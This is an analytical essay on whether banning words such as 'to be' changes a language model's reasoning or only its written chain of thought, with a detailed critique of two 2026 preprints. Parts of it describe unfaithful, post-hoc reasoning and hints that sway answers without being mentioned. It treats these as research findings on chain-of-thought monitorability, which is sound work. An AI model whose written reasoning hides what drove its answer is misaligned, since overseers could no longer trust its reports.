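# Whether changing the words a language model reasons in changes its reasoning or only its report

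## Stated reasoning, its causes, and what a change of words could show

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When asked a hard question, most current models write out some working, which researchers call a chain of thought, before giving the answer. The chain of thought improves results on many problems that take several steps, and people can read it when they want to know where an answer came from.

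A user can easily change the words a model reasons in by forbidding the verb "to be", demanding shorthand, or asking for the reasoning in another language, and the answers often change too. Jehu-Appiah (2026), in *Umwelt Engineering*, banned two common verbs in turn, saw accuracy rise on some tasks and fall on others, and concluded that the bans had altered the models' cognition. They may have, but a ban could also change only the text that presents the answer and not the process that picks it. Or it could change that process for a reason unrelated to the missing verb. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing what role the written reasoning plays in producing the answer.

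### Two routes from question to answer

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the whole procedure of generation in one line:

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

Here S(0) is the user's input, M is the model, and ⊕ means "add to the end". On each pass, the model takes in everything written so far, computes one more token and appends it. It produces both its working and its answer in this same loop.

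Only the tokens carry over from one pass to the next. Modern systems do cache earlier internal results to save time, but Levy and colleagues point out that the model could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. They compare the model to a person with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word to the board before each reset. This person would write down partial results, but would also do sums in their head and write only the total, and might use abbreviations that nobody else could follow.

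Written reasoning matters because a model can do only a limited number of dependent steps in a single pass. Information moves through a fixed stack of layers, and Korbak and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that it can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a written token. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text somewhere, but they warn that other relevant reasoning may never appear there.

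When the model writes its answer, it can draw on both its written reasoning and the original question. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) write these two routes as P → C → A, from prompt through chain of thought to answer, and P → A, directly from prompt to answer through computation that the text doesn't show. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) uses the same three variables in its causal analysis and adds a fourth for reasoning models, which think at length before writing up their steps.

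In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) illustrate how the routes can compete. They corrupt one word of a model's working on a factual question, changing "from" to "to". When working in English, the model recalls the fact and keeps its answer despite the error. The same model is less able to recall facts in Yoruba, so there it follows the corrupted word and chooses another option. The routes may well also share mechanisms. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), interventions on one set of internal features (patterns of activity inside the model) had similar effects whether the model reasoned in writing or answered directly.

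### What makes an explanation faithful

The standard definition of faithfulness comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the process behind the model's answer, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. The paper describes a system in which a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote, composes a justification for whatever the model decided. The justification may be very convincing, but nothing guarantees that it is faithful. Readers can't judge whether it is, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation.

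Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted faithfulness to be judged by degree. An explanation only approximates the computation it explains, so a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one.

How much an explanation may leave out is a point on which researchers differ. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, treat a text that omits an influence as incomplete, and they deny that incompleteness proves unfaithfulness. A computation spread over a whole network has to lose detail on its way into a few sentences. Jia and colleagues are stricter. They ask for three properties at once:

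- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. Given the chain of thought, little uncertainty remains about the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Given the chain of thought, the prompt has almost nothing to add about the answer.
- Necessity: A depends causally on C. Altering the chain of thought alters the answer.

None of these implies another. A text can contain enough to determine the answer while the model ignores it and answers from memory. A model can also depend heavily on a text that omits something in the prompt that affected its answer. Resck and colleagues use "reliance" for what Jia and colleagues call "necessity", and "reliance" is the handier word.

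A text can be "complete" by the formula above and still omit something that influenced the answer. Suppose the prompt mentions that a professor favours option B, and this remark shifts the model's working toward B without being mentioned in it. If the working accounts for the answer on its own, the formula counts the text as complete because the prompt adds nothing further, even though someone reading the text would not learn about the professor. Zaman and Srivastava's sense, in which a complete text names what influenced the answer, is closer to what most readers would expect the word to mean.

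Researchers often measure reliance in place of faithfulness because it is easier to measure. Resck and colleagues do so openly, altering the chain of thought and recording how far the model's confidence in its original answer shifts. But reliance is an imperfect substitute. Experiments in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found unfaithful text more often on questions where the model had weak beliefs about the answer. Answers that stayed the same with or without a chain of thought occurred mostly where the model's beliefs were strong. If low reliance were the same as unfaithfulness, the two should have occurred on the same questions.

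In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Parcalabescu and Frank raise a more basic objection. They argue that tests based only on what a model writes check whether its outputs agree with one another but don't examine its internal process. Nobody has really answered this objection. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because each proxy rests on its own assumptions and the results vary with the task and the model. However, changing the text and observing the effect on the answer does establish something about causes, which are the subject of a good part of the dispute over banned words.

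### What "cognition" can mean here

In working towards their definition, Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a model's reasoning process is and how two such processes could be compared. One working assumption they find in the literature is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. This assumption would settle the debate over word bans, because a change in the model's answers would imply a change in its reasoning.

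But the conclusion then rests entirely on the assumption, which is doubtful. Levy and colleagues take a program that prints the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, a sequence from counting problems) and observe that nobody can tell from the numbers how the program computed them. Quite different processes can produce the same output, and outputs can differ merely because of a slip at the last step.

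If "cognition" means the entire computation, the claim that changing a model's words changes its cognition is trivially true and needs no experiment. Each token is part of the input to the next pass, so any change of vocabulary changes the computation. Replacing "big" with "large", for example, slightly changes the numbers inside the network from that point on.

The claim worth testing concerns the inferences that select the answer: which facts the model brings up, which cases it considers, and which options it rules out and why. Suppose three pens cost 2 dollars and a model has to find the price of twelve. It writes, "There are four groups of three, so the price is 8 dollars." Under a ban on "to be" it writes, "Twelve pens make four groups of three, which cost 8 dollars." This is the same inference in different tokens. Now suppose the ban instead leads it to write, "One pen costs 67 cents,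 so twelve cost 8.04." That is a different line of reasoning with a different answer, and it would be fair to say that the ban changed the model's cognition, provided the model uses what it wrote.

### Three positions on that proviso

The boldest position, called here the identity view, is that a model's words are its thinking. Jehu-Appiah holds it with little hedging, arguing that a human being can also think with imagery, emotion and muscle memory, while a standard language model has "no such sub-linguistic remainder". On this view, taking away "to be" also takes away a class of mental operations, because the model has nowhere else to perform them. Taken literally, this can't be right, because each pass runs through many layers of computation before a token comes out, and some of that computation never appears in the text. The objection doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which particular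 words in the written reasoning have effects that no paraphrase would have.

On the carrier view, the model needs the text to reason, but the exact wording doesn't matter. The model has to write down "four groups of three" in some form, and any phrasing it can read back will do. Levy and colleagues describe the tokens as the working state of a computation, which seems to fit this view. But they also imagine a program that stores every Catalan number with 10 added, so that 42 appears as 52, and subtracts the 10 whenever it reads the numbers back. An editor who corrected the stored numbers would ruin the calculation. If language models do anything similar with ordinary phrases, the text carries the reasoning, but its wording is not interchangeable.

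On the report view, the model reaches its answer outside the written reasoning, which only presents it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines such post-hoc reasoning as intermediate steps constructed backwards to rationalize a predetermined answer. Arcuschin and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) that reasoning can be post hoc even when it is written before the answer, because a model can implicitly fix its conclusion early and then build the justification. Their evidence is behavioural, and they concede that it falls short of a full analysis of the mechanism.

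Probably no model fits one view on every question. The same model might recall a capital city and need its working for long division.

Suppose a model gets 80% of a test right, and 86% when an instruction forbids some word. (All figures in this example are invented.) Any of the three views can explain the 6-point gain. The forbidden word may have been inviting a bad inference. The instruction may have led the model to write out better steps, with the wording incidental. Or the instruction itself may have changed the hidden computation, with the new text only a side effect. Checking that the model avoided the word doesn't show which view is right, because it would avoid the word under all three. Reading the new text and finding it more thorough doesn't show this either, since that is a judgement of plausibility.

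### Swapping the texts

To get further, an experimenter has to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the text it produced. The generation loop allows this because a model keeps no memory of having written its reasoning, so the experimenter can stop it, substitute other text and let it continue. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian AI institute, states that a restarted model cannot distinguish its own reasoning from a modified version.

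Write i for the ordinary instruction and i′ for the ban. C(i) is the working that the model writes under i, and A(i, C(i)) is its accuracy when it answers with i in the prompt and C(i) on the board. Then:

Total effect = A(i′, C(i′)) − A(i, C(i))

Direct effect = A(i′, C(i)) − A(i, C(i))

Effect through the text = A(i, C(i′)) − A(i, C(i))

To measure the direct effect, a researcher changes the instruction but keeps the old text. To measure the effect through the text, the researcher keeps the old instruction and substitutes the text the model wrote under the ban.

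In the invented example, the old text under the new instruction scores 81%, and the new text under the old instruction scores 85%. The direct effect is 81 − 80 = 1 point, and the effect through the text is 85 − 80 = 5 points. Most of the gain comes through the text the model wrote, which counts against the report view, at least for this model on this test. Such conclusions need a large enough sample. With 1,000 questions, the standard error on an accuracy of 80% is about 1.3 points, so a direct effect of 1 point could easily be noise.

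The two effects, 1 and 5 points, add up to the total of 6 here, but they don't always. Judea Pearl introduced this decomposition in 2001, and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) gives the exact relation, in which the total effect equals the effect through the text minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from i′ back to i. Suppose the new text had scored only 81% under the old instruction. Then each effect would be 1 point, and the other 4 of the 6 points would come from the two changes in combination, because the new text would help much more with the ban still in the prompt. An experimenter who ran only the first swap, got 81% and credited the other 5 points to the text would miss this, so both swaps are necessary.

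Researchers have run versions of this design, but the studies below varied the question or a hint, not the vocabulary. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) changed the question and measured the effects in points of accuracy. For GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps, the effect through the text was 40 points and the direct effect was 22. On a test of causal understanding, the direct effect was larger, at 48 points against 29 through the text. For the older ChatGPT on school mathematics, the effect through the text was 56 points and the direct effect about 1. These models are long out of date, but later work has also found that the split depends on the task and the model.

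Zaman and Srivastava compared prompts with and without a hint that a professor favoured a particular answer, and used the same two differences to measure how the hint changed the probability of that answer. They focused on chains of thought that never mentioned the hint. Across three small models and three sets of questions, the hint's effect through the text was reliably different from zero. It was larger than the direct effect for one model on two of the question sets, and smaller for another model on two.

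In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took the reasoning a model had written for a question with a misleading hint, cut it off after a given sentence, pasted it under the same question without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times. Over 40 problems, the share of hinted answers rose gradually as more sentences were included, and usually no single sentence was responsible. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) applies the method to medical questions and explains that, because the new prompt contains no cue, any shift toward the cued answer must come through the transplanted text.

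The same logic holds for a banned word, except that in practice the whole text has to be transferred. A model that finished the working under the old instruction would start using the banned word again.

### Keeping the steps and changing the words

A swap can show that the gain came from the text, but not whether it came from the wording or the steps, because C(i′) lacks the forbidden word and may also contain different steps. A third arm separates these by rewording the old working to obey the ban, without changing any step, and putting the result under the old instruction. If accuracy rises to 85%, the new wording was enough to produce the gain. If it stays at 80%, the gain came with the new steps.

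In their pure forms, the three views predict the following for the invented test:

| Instruction and text | Identity view | Carrier view | Report view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction, its own text | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Ban, its own text | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Ban, old text | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| Ordinary instruction, new text | 86% | 86% | 80% |
| Ordinary instruction, old text reworded to obey the ban | close to 86% | 80% | 80% |

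An ordinary accuracy comparison provides only the top two rows, where the columns are identical. Only the bottom row distinguishes the identity view from the carrier view.

That row is also the hardest to measure well. Macar and colleagues found that inserting sentences a model would not have produced itself, such as handwritten ones or ones from another model, into its reasoning had small and unstable effects. Sentences with the same intended meaning that the model generated in place had much larger effects. Their scenarios involved decisions about blackmail and whistleblowing, so the finding may not carry over to test questions, but a flat 80% could show only that phrasing unlike the model's own had little effect on it. Rewording may also change the steps themselves. Resck and colleagues found that their own paraphrases changed answers twice as often as a deliberate one-word mistake did.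 A sensible precaution is to have the same model do the rewording, check the steps afterwards, and reword the old text a second time without the ban, to measure the effect of rewriting by itself.

Jehu-Appiah would have a reply even to a clean 80% in the bottom row. *Umwelt Engineering* proposes that removing a habitual word forces more explicit reasoning. On that account, the ban works by changing which steps the model writes, so putting the old steps in new words would never have shown the benefit. The reply is fair, but it gives up the strong form of the identity view and leaves open why the steps changed. The meaning of the missing verb might be responsible, or any equally elaborate instruction might have had the same effect. Swapping texts can't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so requires a comparison instruction that matches the ban in everything except the feature supposed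 to cause the effect, and Jehu-Appiah names the lack of one as the experiment's main limitation.

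## The first experiment: reasoning without “to be” or “to have”

Jehu-Appiah posted *Umwelt Engineering* in March 2026 as a preprint, a paper released before peer review. It reports two experiments, one measuring accuracy under bans on "to be" and "to have", and the other testing whether agents that write under different rules find different bugs in software. Jehu-Appiah uses both to argue for the identity view, that whoever designs a model's language designs its thinking, and presents this design work as a third kind of engineering, after prompt engineering and context engineering. Prompt engineering is wording the task, context engineering is supplying the information, and Umwelt engineering is choosing the language in which the model handles everything.

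### Where the idea came from

"Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as an organism perceives it. A tick's Umwelt, his best-known example, contains little beyond the smell of a mammal, warmth and touch. Jehu-Appiah applies the idea to language models, arguing that a model's vocabulary determines which concepts exist for it and its grammar determines which relationships it can express.

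The ban on "to be" comes from general semantics, a school of thought that Alfred Korzybski set out in *Science and Sanity* in 1933. Korzybski held that people confuse words with the things they describe. His student D. David Bourland devised E-Prime, English without any form of "to be", in the late 1940s and published it in 1965. Bourland objected mainly to statements of identity ("he is a failure") and to descriptions that present an opinion as a property ("the film is boring"), but he banned the whole verb because that rule was simpler. *On the Existence of Powerful Natural Languages* counts E-Prime among the milder products of an old hope, which Leibniz shared, that a better-designed language would make its users think better.

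A writer using E-Prime might replace "The new drug is the cause of the rash" with "The rash appeared two days after the patient started the new drug, and faded when she stopped." The new version adds evidence that the original left out, which is the kind of improvement E-Prime's supporters hope for. But "The new drug caused the rash" also obeys the rule and is no more explicit than the original. Critics within general semantics similarly complained that "his stupid plan failed" judges the plan without using "to be."

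The psychotherapist Albert Ellis recounted that Korzybski had one group of students stop using "to be" while another group wrote as usual, and that the first group's marks rose by a full letter grade. But the restriction also gave those students a reason to check every sentence, so the improvement may have come from the extra checking rather than from avoiding the verb. The 2026 experiment doesn't separate these two explanations either.

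Jehu-Appiah also draws on linguistic relativity, the hypothesis that the language people speak influences how they think. Jehu-Appiah speaks English and Kasem, a language of northern Ghana, and reports reasoning differently about the same problem in each. Linguists have largely abandoned the strong form of the hypothesis, which holds that language sets the limits of thought, but the preprint applies it to language models.

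Psychologists who test linguistic relativity on people need a nonverbal measure of thought, since speakers of different languages will produce different sentences anyway. John Lucy showed speakers of English and of Yucatec Maya an object and asked which of two others was more like it. English speakers tended to match by shape and Maya speakers by material, which matches a difference in how the two languages treat nouns. In tests of spatial memory, people study a row of objects, turn around to face another table and rebuild the row. Speakers of Dutch, who describe positions as left and right, tend to preserve the left-to-right order, while speakers of languages that use compass-like directions tend to preserve the compass order. But such groups differ in much besides language, and the participants may be silently talking themselves through the task. Some experimenters therefore have people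 repeat syllables or digits while they work, to see whether the difference disappears.

A language model is easier to test than a person because the same model can answer the same questions with and without a ban on “to be” or “to have”. This rules out differences in upbringing, and the experimenter can count right answers without judging the prose. But the experimenter has to impose the ban through an instruction, which affects the model in other ways besides removing a word.

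### Three models and seven tasks

Jehu-Appiah gave 130 multiple-choice questions to three small, inexpensive models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered every question four times in ordinary English, four times in E-Prime and four times under No-Have, which forbade "to have" as a main verb but allowed it as an auxiliary ("has finished"). In each set of four, one run used temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, and the other three allowed some randomness. Of 4,680 planned trials, 4,470 finished, and 4,344 of those produced an answer the scoring program could read.

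The proposed mechanism, called the cognitive restructuring hypothesis, is that removing a habitual word makes a model reason explicitly about what the word let it leave out. On this account, "the patient has a right to refuse" treats a right as a kind of property, and a model that can't write the sentence has to spell out how an action affects the patient's autonomy. "The cause is X" likewise lets a model name a cause without explaining the mechanism. Jehu-Appiah therefore predicted that E-Prime would help with causal reasoning and ethical dilemmas but hurt syllogisms, which rely on sentences like "X is a Y". No-Have was expected to help with ethical dilemmas, classification and epistemic calibration (matching confidence to the evidence). Neither ban was expected to affect maths.

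The table shows accuracy pooled across all three models. The figures in brackets are the changes from ordinary English, in percentage points, as the preprint reports them.

| Task | Questions | Ordinary English | No-Have | E-Prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical dilemmas | 15 | 76.6% | 95.6% (+19.1) | 92.1% (+15.5) |
| Classification | 20 | 93.0% | 99.6% (+6.5) | 96.2% (+3.1) |
| Epistemic calibration | 20 | 68.7% | 76.1% (+7.4) | 63.0% (−5.7) |
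| Causal reasoning | 15 | 76.7% | 81.5% (+4.9) | 90.8% (+14.1) |
| Maths word problems | 20 | 92.5% | 93.9% (+1.5) | 92.8% (+0.4) |
| Analogical reasoning | 20 | 76.2% | 74.9% (−1.4) | 73.2% (−3.0) |
| Syllogisms | 20 | 100.0% | 97.9% (−2.1) | 96.6% (−3.4) |
| All tasks | 130 | 83.5% | 88.6% | 85.4% |

The results all went in the direction predicted above, which deserves some credit. No-Have also beat E-Prime on six of the seven tasks. Jehu-Appiah had added No-Have as an exploratory second ban and had not expected this result.

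The models followed the No-Have rule completely in 92.8% of trials but the E-Prime rule in only 48.1%. More than half of the E-Prime answers therefore contain "to be", so the E-Prime column mostly shows what happens when a model tries to avoid the verb, whether or not it succeeds.

Jehu-Appiah reads the mix of gains and losses as a sign that the bans redirect thought, since a general boost would raise every score. But the syllogism score started at 100%, so any disturbance could only lower it. The largest gains came on tasks with plenty of room to improve. Room for improvement doesn't fully explain the results, though, because analogical reasoning started at 76.2% and fell slightly under both bans.

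E-Prime also shortened the answers by 16 to 33% on every task except maths, and No-Have shortened them slightly more. This fits poorly with one of the preprint's suggestions, that avoiding a word adds reasoning steps by forcing roundabout phrasing. A shorter answer can still contain more steps, but one would expect roundabout phrasing to make answers longer.

Most of the improvement came from one model. In ordinary English, Gemini got 41.7% of the ethical dilemmas right, compared with 91.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 98.2% for Haiku. No-Have raised Gemini's score by 46.3 points, and E-Prime raised it by 42.3. Since each model contributed about a third of the trials, Gemini accounts for roughly 15 points of the 19-point gain from No-Have on this task. It also accounts for about 12 points of the 14-point gain from E-Prime on causal reasoning.

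Jehu-Appiah urges caution about these gains because Gemini's baselines were "barely above chance". That description is wrong, since guessing among four options gives 25%, but caution is still justified. A model that fails where two comparable models do almost perfectly may have trouble with something other than ethics. It might reach the length limit before it finishes, or give its choice in a form that the scoring program misreads. A ban that shortened the answers could fix either problem without changing the reasoning. Reading Gemini's wrong answers would probably show whether this happened.

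For ethical dilemmas, both bans had p-values below 0.001, which overstate the strength of the evidence. The experiment used only 15 dilemmas, and each could count 12 times per condition (four runs on each of three models), although repeats of the same question tend to give the same result. In a follow-up that rejected the restructuring hypothesis, *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints*, Jehu-Appiah (2026) concedes that treating such trials as independent makes p-values too small.

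### Is a ban more than a prompt?

Jehu-Appiah answers the objection that a vocabulary ban is just another prompt instruction by arguing that a ban changes the medium in which the model does every task, whereas "reason step by step" gives it a strategy within standard English. The preprint offers four arguments for this distinction.

One argument is based on differences between models. E-Prime changed each model's accuracy on seven tasks, and these changes can be correlated between models. The correlation between Haiku and GPT-4o-mini was −0.75, meaning that E-Prime tended to help one where it hurt the other. The correlation was −0.36 between Haiku and Gemini, and +0.43 between Gemini and GPT-4o-mini. According to the argument, an ordinary instruction would help models broadly, so opposite effects suggest that E-Prime interacts with something inside each model. The experiment did not include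 an ordinary instruction for comparison.

A correlation over seven tasks is also imprecise. Using Fisher's approximation, the 95% interval around −0.75 runs from about −0.96 to just above zero. Haiku's scores hardly changed, with differences between −4.7 and +2.7 points, and on a task with 80 trials, 4.7 points is about four answers. A single task may have produced much of the correlation, since Haiku's biggest gain and GPT-4o-mini's biggest loss were both on epistemic calibration. In the follow-up, Jehu-Appiah found a correlation of −0.098 for the same two models.

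Under E-Prime, GPT-4o-mini's score on epistemic calibration fell from 53.8% to 26.2%, which is about chance. Jehu-Appiah calls this the catastrophic failure of a specific capacity. The model relied on sentences like "the evidence is inconclusive" to express degrees of confidence, and E-Prime ruled them out. An instruction that merely gave the model more to attend to would have lowered its score gradually.

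The percentages match 43 and 21 right answers out of 80. The 80 trials are 20 questions asked four times each, so a net change of five or six questions could produce the whole drop. The drop is big, but it is also the worst of 42 results (three models, seven tasks, two bans), so chance may account for some of its size. The explanation is less convincing than the drop itself, because E-Prime still allows "probably", "weakly" and "might", and the model can still write "the evidence remains inconclusive". The drop also gives the hypothesis little support, because the hypothesis can explain the opposite result too. In the follow-up, Jehu-Appiah predicted that E-Prime would *improve* this very task, because a model that can't write "I am confident" has to give its grounds.

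Jehu-Appiah next looks at the 675 trials in which the model obeyed E-Prime perfectly. In these trials, the gain on ethical dilemmas grew from 15.5 to 16.9 points, the gain on maths grew from 0.4 to 4.1, and the loss on epistemic calibration shrank from 5.7 to 1.7, though the gain on causal reasoning fell from 14.1 to 13.1. If the ban only burdened the model's attention, full obedience should be the greatest burden and lower accuracy on every task.

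This comparison is flawed because the compliant trials are not a random sample. A short answer to an easy question gives a model fewer chances to break the rule, and it is more likely to be right anyway. The models also differ in how often they comply. In the follow-up, Haiku broke the E-Prime rule at the first attempt in about a third of trials and Gemini Flash Lite in about four fifths. If the first experiment was similar, keeping only compliant trials would keep a larger share of Haiku's. Haiku scored 89% on epistemic calibration in ordinary English, so this would raise the average even if the ban had no effect.

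The filtered figures also don't support the claim about GPT-4o-mini. If the absence of "to be" had destroyed the model's ability to judge confidence, accuracy should have been lowest in the trials where the verb really was absent. The pooled figures show nearly the reverse, though they can't refute the claim because of the same selection problem.

The remaining argument is the most direct and the best of the four. It uses each ban as an active control for the other, and the two had different effects. On epistemic calibration, No-Have gained 7.4 points and E-Prime lost 5.7, a gap of 13.1. On causal reasoning, E-Prime gained nearly three times as much as No-Have. Both prompts are elaborate and make the model monitor its wording, so the effects should have been similar if that monitoring were all that mattered.

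Jehu-Appiah writes that the two conditions share every feature except the vocabulary they target, but the prompts printed in the preprint's appendices differ in other ways. The No-Have prompt includes two worked examples, one of which turns "The argument has a flaw" into "a flaw appears in the argument". The E-Prime prompt has no examples, and it instructs the model to "restructure your reasoning", not merely rephrase it. That instruction alone could produce a gain under E-Prime. E-Prime is also much harder to obey, as the compliance figures show, so a gap between the two conditions could reflect difficulty rather than the meaning of either verb. More than half of the 13.1-point gap comes from GPT-4o-mini's collapse, so three of the four arguments depend on the same 80 answers.

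Even with perfectly matched prompts, comparing the two bans could only explain how their effects differ. But the biggest effect in the experiment was one they shared, a gain of more than 15 points in accuracy on ethical dilemmas. A ban on words unrelated to ethics might have produced the same gain. Jehu-Appiah suggests an outside comparison, such as an instruction to keep every sentence under 15 words.

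### Sixteen agents looking for bugs

The second experiment tests whether several agents under different language rules together notice more than any one does alone, rather than whether one ban makes one model more accurate. That result would be expected if the rules open up different views of a problem. Jehu-Appiah set up 16 agents, all running on Haiku 4.5. One had an ordinary debugging prompt, and each of the others had an extra rule, such as E-Prime, no negation, as few words as possible, an analogy from outside software, or a statement of what would differ if an assumption were false. The agents worked on 17 problems, most of them software bugs, with 51 known findings in total. Haiku also extracted the claims from each agent's output and judged whether they matched the findings.

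The control agent caught 45 of the 51, or 88.2%. Five agents with rules matched it, and none beat it. The E-Prime agent caught 41. The worst agent, which had to attach a confidence level to every claim, caught 39.

All 16 agents together covered all 51 findings, and so did a trio of the analogical, counterfactual and minimal-wording agents. Jehu-Appiah picked this trio step by step using Shapley values, which measure how much each agent adds on average to the groups it could join. Of the 560 possible trios, 45 (8%) reached full coverage, and the median trio found 49 of the 51 findings. Jehu-Appiah proposes a second mechanism based on this evidence, cognitive diversification, in which different rules bring out different abilities that the model already has.

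All 45 perfect trios contain the counterfactual agent. It was the only agent that identified an ambiguity in an instruction to remove duplicates while "preserving order", which doesn't specify whether to keep an item's first occurrence or its last. A trio made up of that agent and two others chosen at random has a 43% chance (45 in 105) of full coverage. So the result depends heavily on that agent identifying the ambiguity in a single run.

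It is also doubtful that this agent's rule is about language, since it removes no words. It requires the model to consider what would follow if an assumption were false. That looks like an instruction about what to think about, which would make it prompt engineering by the preprint's own definition. Jehu-Appiah answers that the rule applied to everything and never mentioned ambiguous specifications. But "question every assumption" is just as general, and few people would call it a change of language.

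The comparison between 100% and 88.2% also sets three attempts against one. Adding agents can't lower a pooled score, and neither can false alarms, because the measure counts only the known findings. Jehu-Appiah chose the trio using the same 51 findings that then gave it a perfect score. Counting all 560 trios shows how unusual a perfect score is among these agents, but not whether the language rules contributed to it. Testing that would have required comparing the trio with three ordinary debugging runs, on problems that hadn't been used to choose either team. The ordinary runs would have needed a higher temperature or reworded prompts, because every agent ran at temperature 0 and repeating the control at that setting would have added nothing.

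## The controlled repeat, with a ban on filler words

In April 2026, five days after the first preprint, Jehu-Appiah posted the follow-up, *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints*. The new experiment was larger and was meant to confirm that removing particular verbs changes how a model reasons. It included a ban on 20 filler words, such as "very" and "just", that was expected to have no effect. The filler-word ban helped more than either verb ban. Jehu-Appiah gave up the cognitive restructuring hypothesis and proposed that any ban helps by disrupting a model's habitual phrasing. The results count heavily against the old hypothesis, but they support the new one less well than Jehu-Appiah claims, and part of the gain may come from how a program read the answers.

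### Five instructions

The experiment used the three small models from before and a larger model from each of the same companies: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered 130 questions of the same seven kinds, four times under each of five instructions, which makes 15,600 planned trials. Every instruction began by asking the model to think carefully, step by step, and to show its reasoning. The rest differed:

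- Control: nothing more, according to the methods section. The appendix adds a line asking for clear, natural English and for accuracy and thoroughness.
- E-Prime: a list of the banned forms of "to be", with eight alternative phrasings. If the first answer broke the rule, the model got feedback and had to try again.
- No-Have: a ban on every form of "to have", now including the auxiliary, with seven alternative phrasings.
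- Elaborated prompt: six pieces of advice about reasoning, such as checking assumptions, considering other interpretations and weighing the evidence. It banned no words.
- Filler-word ban: a list of 20 intensifiers and hedges, including "very", "rather", "somewhat", "basically", "actually" and "certainly", with more precise alternatives.

The filler-word ban is the active control that the first experiment lacked. Like E-Prime, it gives the model a list of words to avoid throughout its answer, but it still allows sentences such as "the cause is X" or "a whale is a mammal". If E-Prime works by blocking such sentences, it should do better than the filler-word ban. The elaborated prompt tests whether the verb bans do more than ordinary good advice. No-Have again provides a second banned verb for comparison.

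The filler words aren't perfectly neutral, because "somewhat" and "certainly" express degrees of confidence. That matters on questions about matching confidence to evidence, but probably not on classification or ethics. A bigger problem is that every comparison instruction either restricts vocabulary or gives advice about reasoning. The second experiment left out the sentence-length rule that Jehu-Appiah had suggested earlier, which would have done neither. Without such a rule, a gain under all three bans could come from restricting words or from imposing any fussy rule about style.

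Jehu-Appiah committed the predictions to version control before scoring any trials. This gives them a timestamp, but it is weaker than registering them with an outside body because the author controls the repository. Jehu-Appiah predicted that E-Prime would improve performance on causal reasoning, analogical reasoning, epistemic calibration and ethical dilemmas, worsen it on syllogisms and classification, and leave it unchanged on maths. The filler-word ban would have little effect on any of these tasks.

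### What happened to accuracy

The main analysis uses 11,919 answers. It leaves out answers that the scoring program couldn't read, second attempts under E-Prime, and answers containing a banned word.

| Task | Control | E-Prime | Elaborated prompt | No-Have | Filler-word ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical dilemmas | 75.3% | 88.7% | 86.4% | 93.5% | 90.3% |
| Classification | 91.5% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 98.1% | 99.1% |
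| Epistemic calibration | 64.7% | 74.5% | 83.2% | 72.4% | 77.1% |
| Causal reasoning | 75.3% | 80.0% | 85.3% | 80.0% | 83.9% |
| Maths word problems | 92.3% | 91.7% | 89.9% | 94.3% | 92.0% |
| Analogical reasoning | 79.7% | 73.2% | 75.2% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Syllogisms | 98.5% | 97.1% | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| All tasks | 83.0% | 86.7% | 87.2% | 88.4% | 89.7% |

The filler-word ban gained 6.7 points overall and E-Prime gained 3.7. These totals may not be comparable, because the mix of questions differs between conditions (E-Prime has only 70 syllogism answers, against about 400 in the other conditions). But weighting every task equally changes little, with gains of 3.4 points for E-Prime, 4.6 for the elaborated prompt, 5.5 for No-Have and 6.2 for the filler-word ban.

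The gain under the filler-word ban was also spread across many questions. Accuracy rose on 68 questions, stayed the same on 37 and fell on 24. All four gains remained statistically significant when Jehu-Appiah ran an analysis that allows for repeated answers to the same question.

According to the abstract, the experiment disconfirmed every prediction of the restructuring hypothesis, but five of the seven predictions for E-Prime came out in the right direction. Only those for analogical reasoning and classification went the wrong way. Counted just as leniently, the results of the filler-word ban match six of the seven, two of them by less than a point. The predictions were derived from the role of "to be" in reasoning, yet they fit a ban that leaves "to be" alone better than they fit E-Prime. This is probably the best argument in the data against the hypothesis, and it doesn't appear in the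 preprint.

Answer length doesn't explain the gains. All three bans shortened the answers on every task, by 5 to 34%, while the elaborated prompt lengthened them by 16 to 59%. The contrast is clearest on causal reasoning, where answers averaged 361 words under the filler-word ban and 588 under the elaborated prompt, but the two scored within 1.4 points of each other. The ordinary answers averaged 482 words and scored lower than both.

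### Depth, and differences between models

The preprint's central claim, "depth inversion", is that the less a banned word matters to logic, the more its removal helps. Jehu-Appiah ranks E-Prime as the deepest intervention, followed by No-Have, the elaborated prompt and the filler-word ban, and reports that the gains fall in perfect inverse order. But No-Have beat the elaborated prompt by 1.2 points, so the order is not perfectly inverse. The elaborated prompt also has no obvious place in the ranking, because it removes no words. Without it, the three bans do line up in inverse order, but three items would fall into any given order by chance one time in six.

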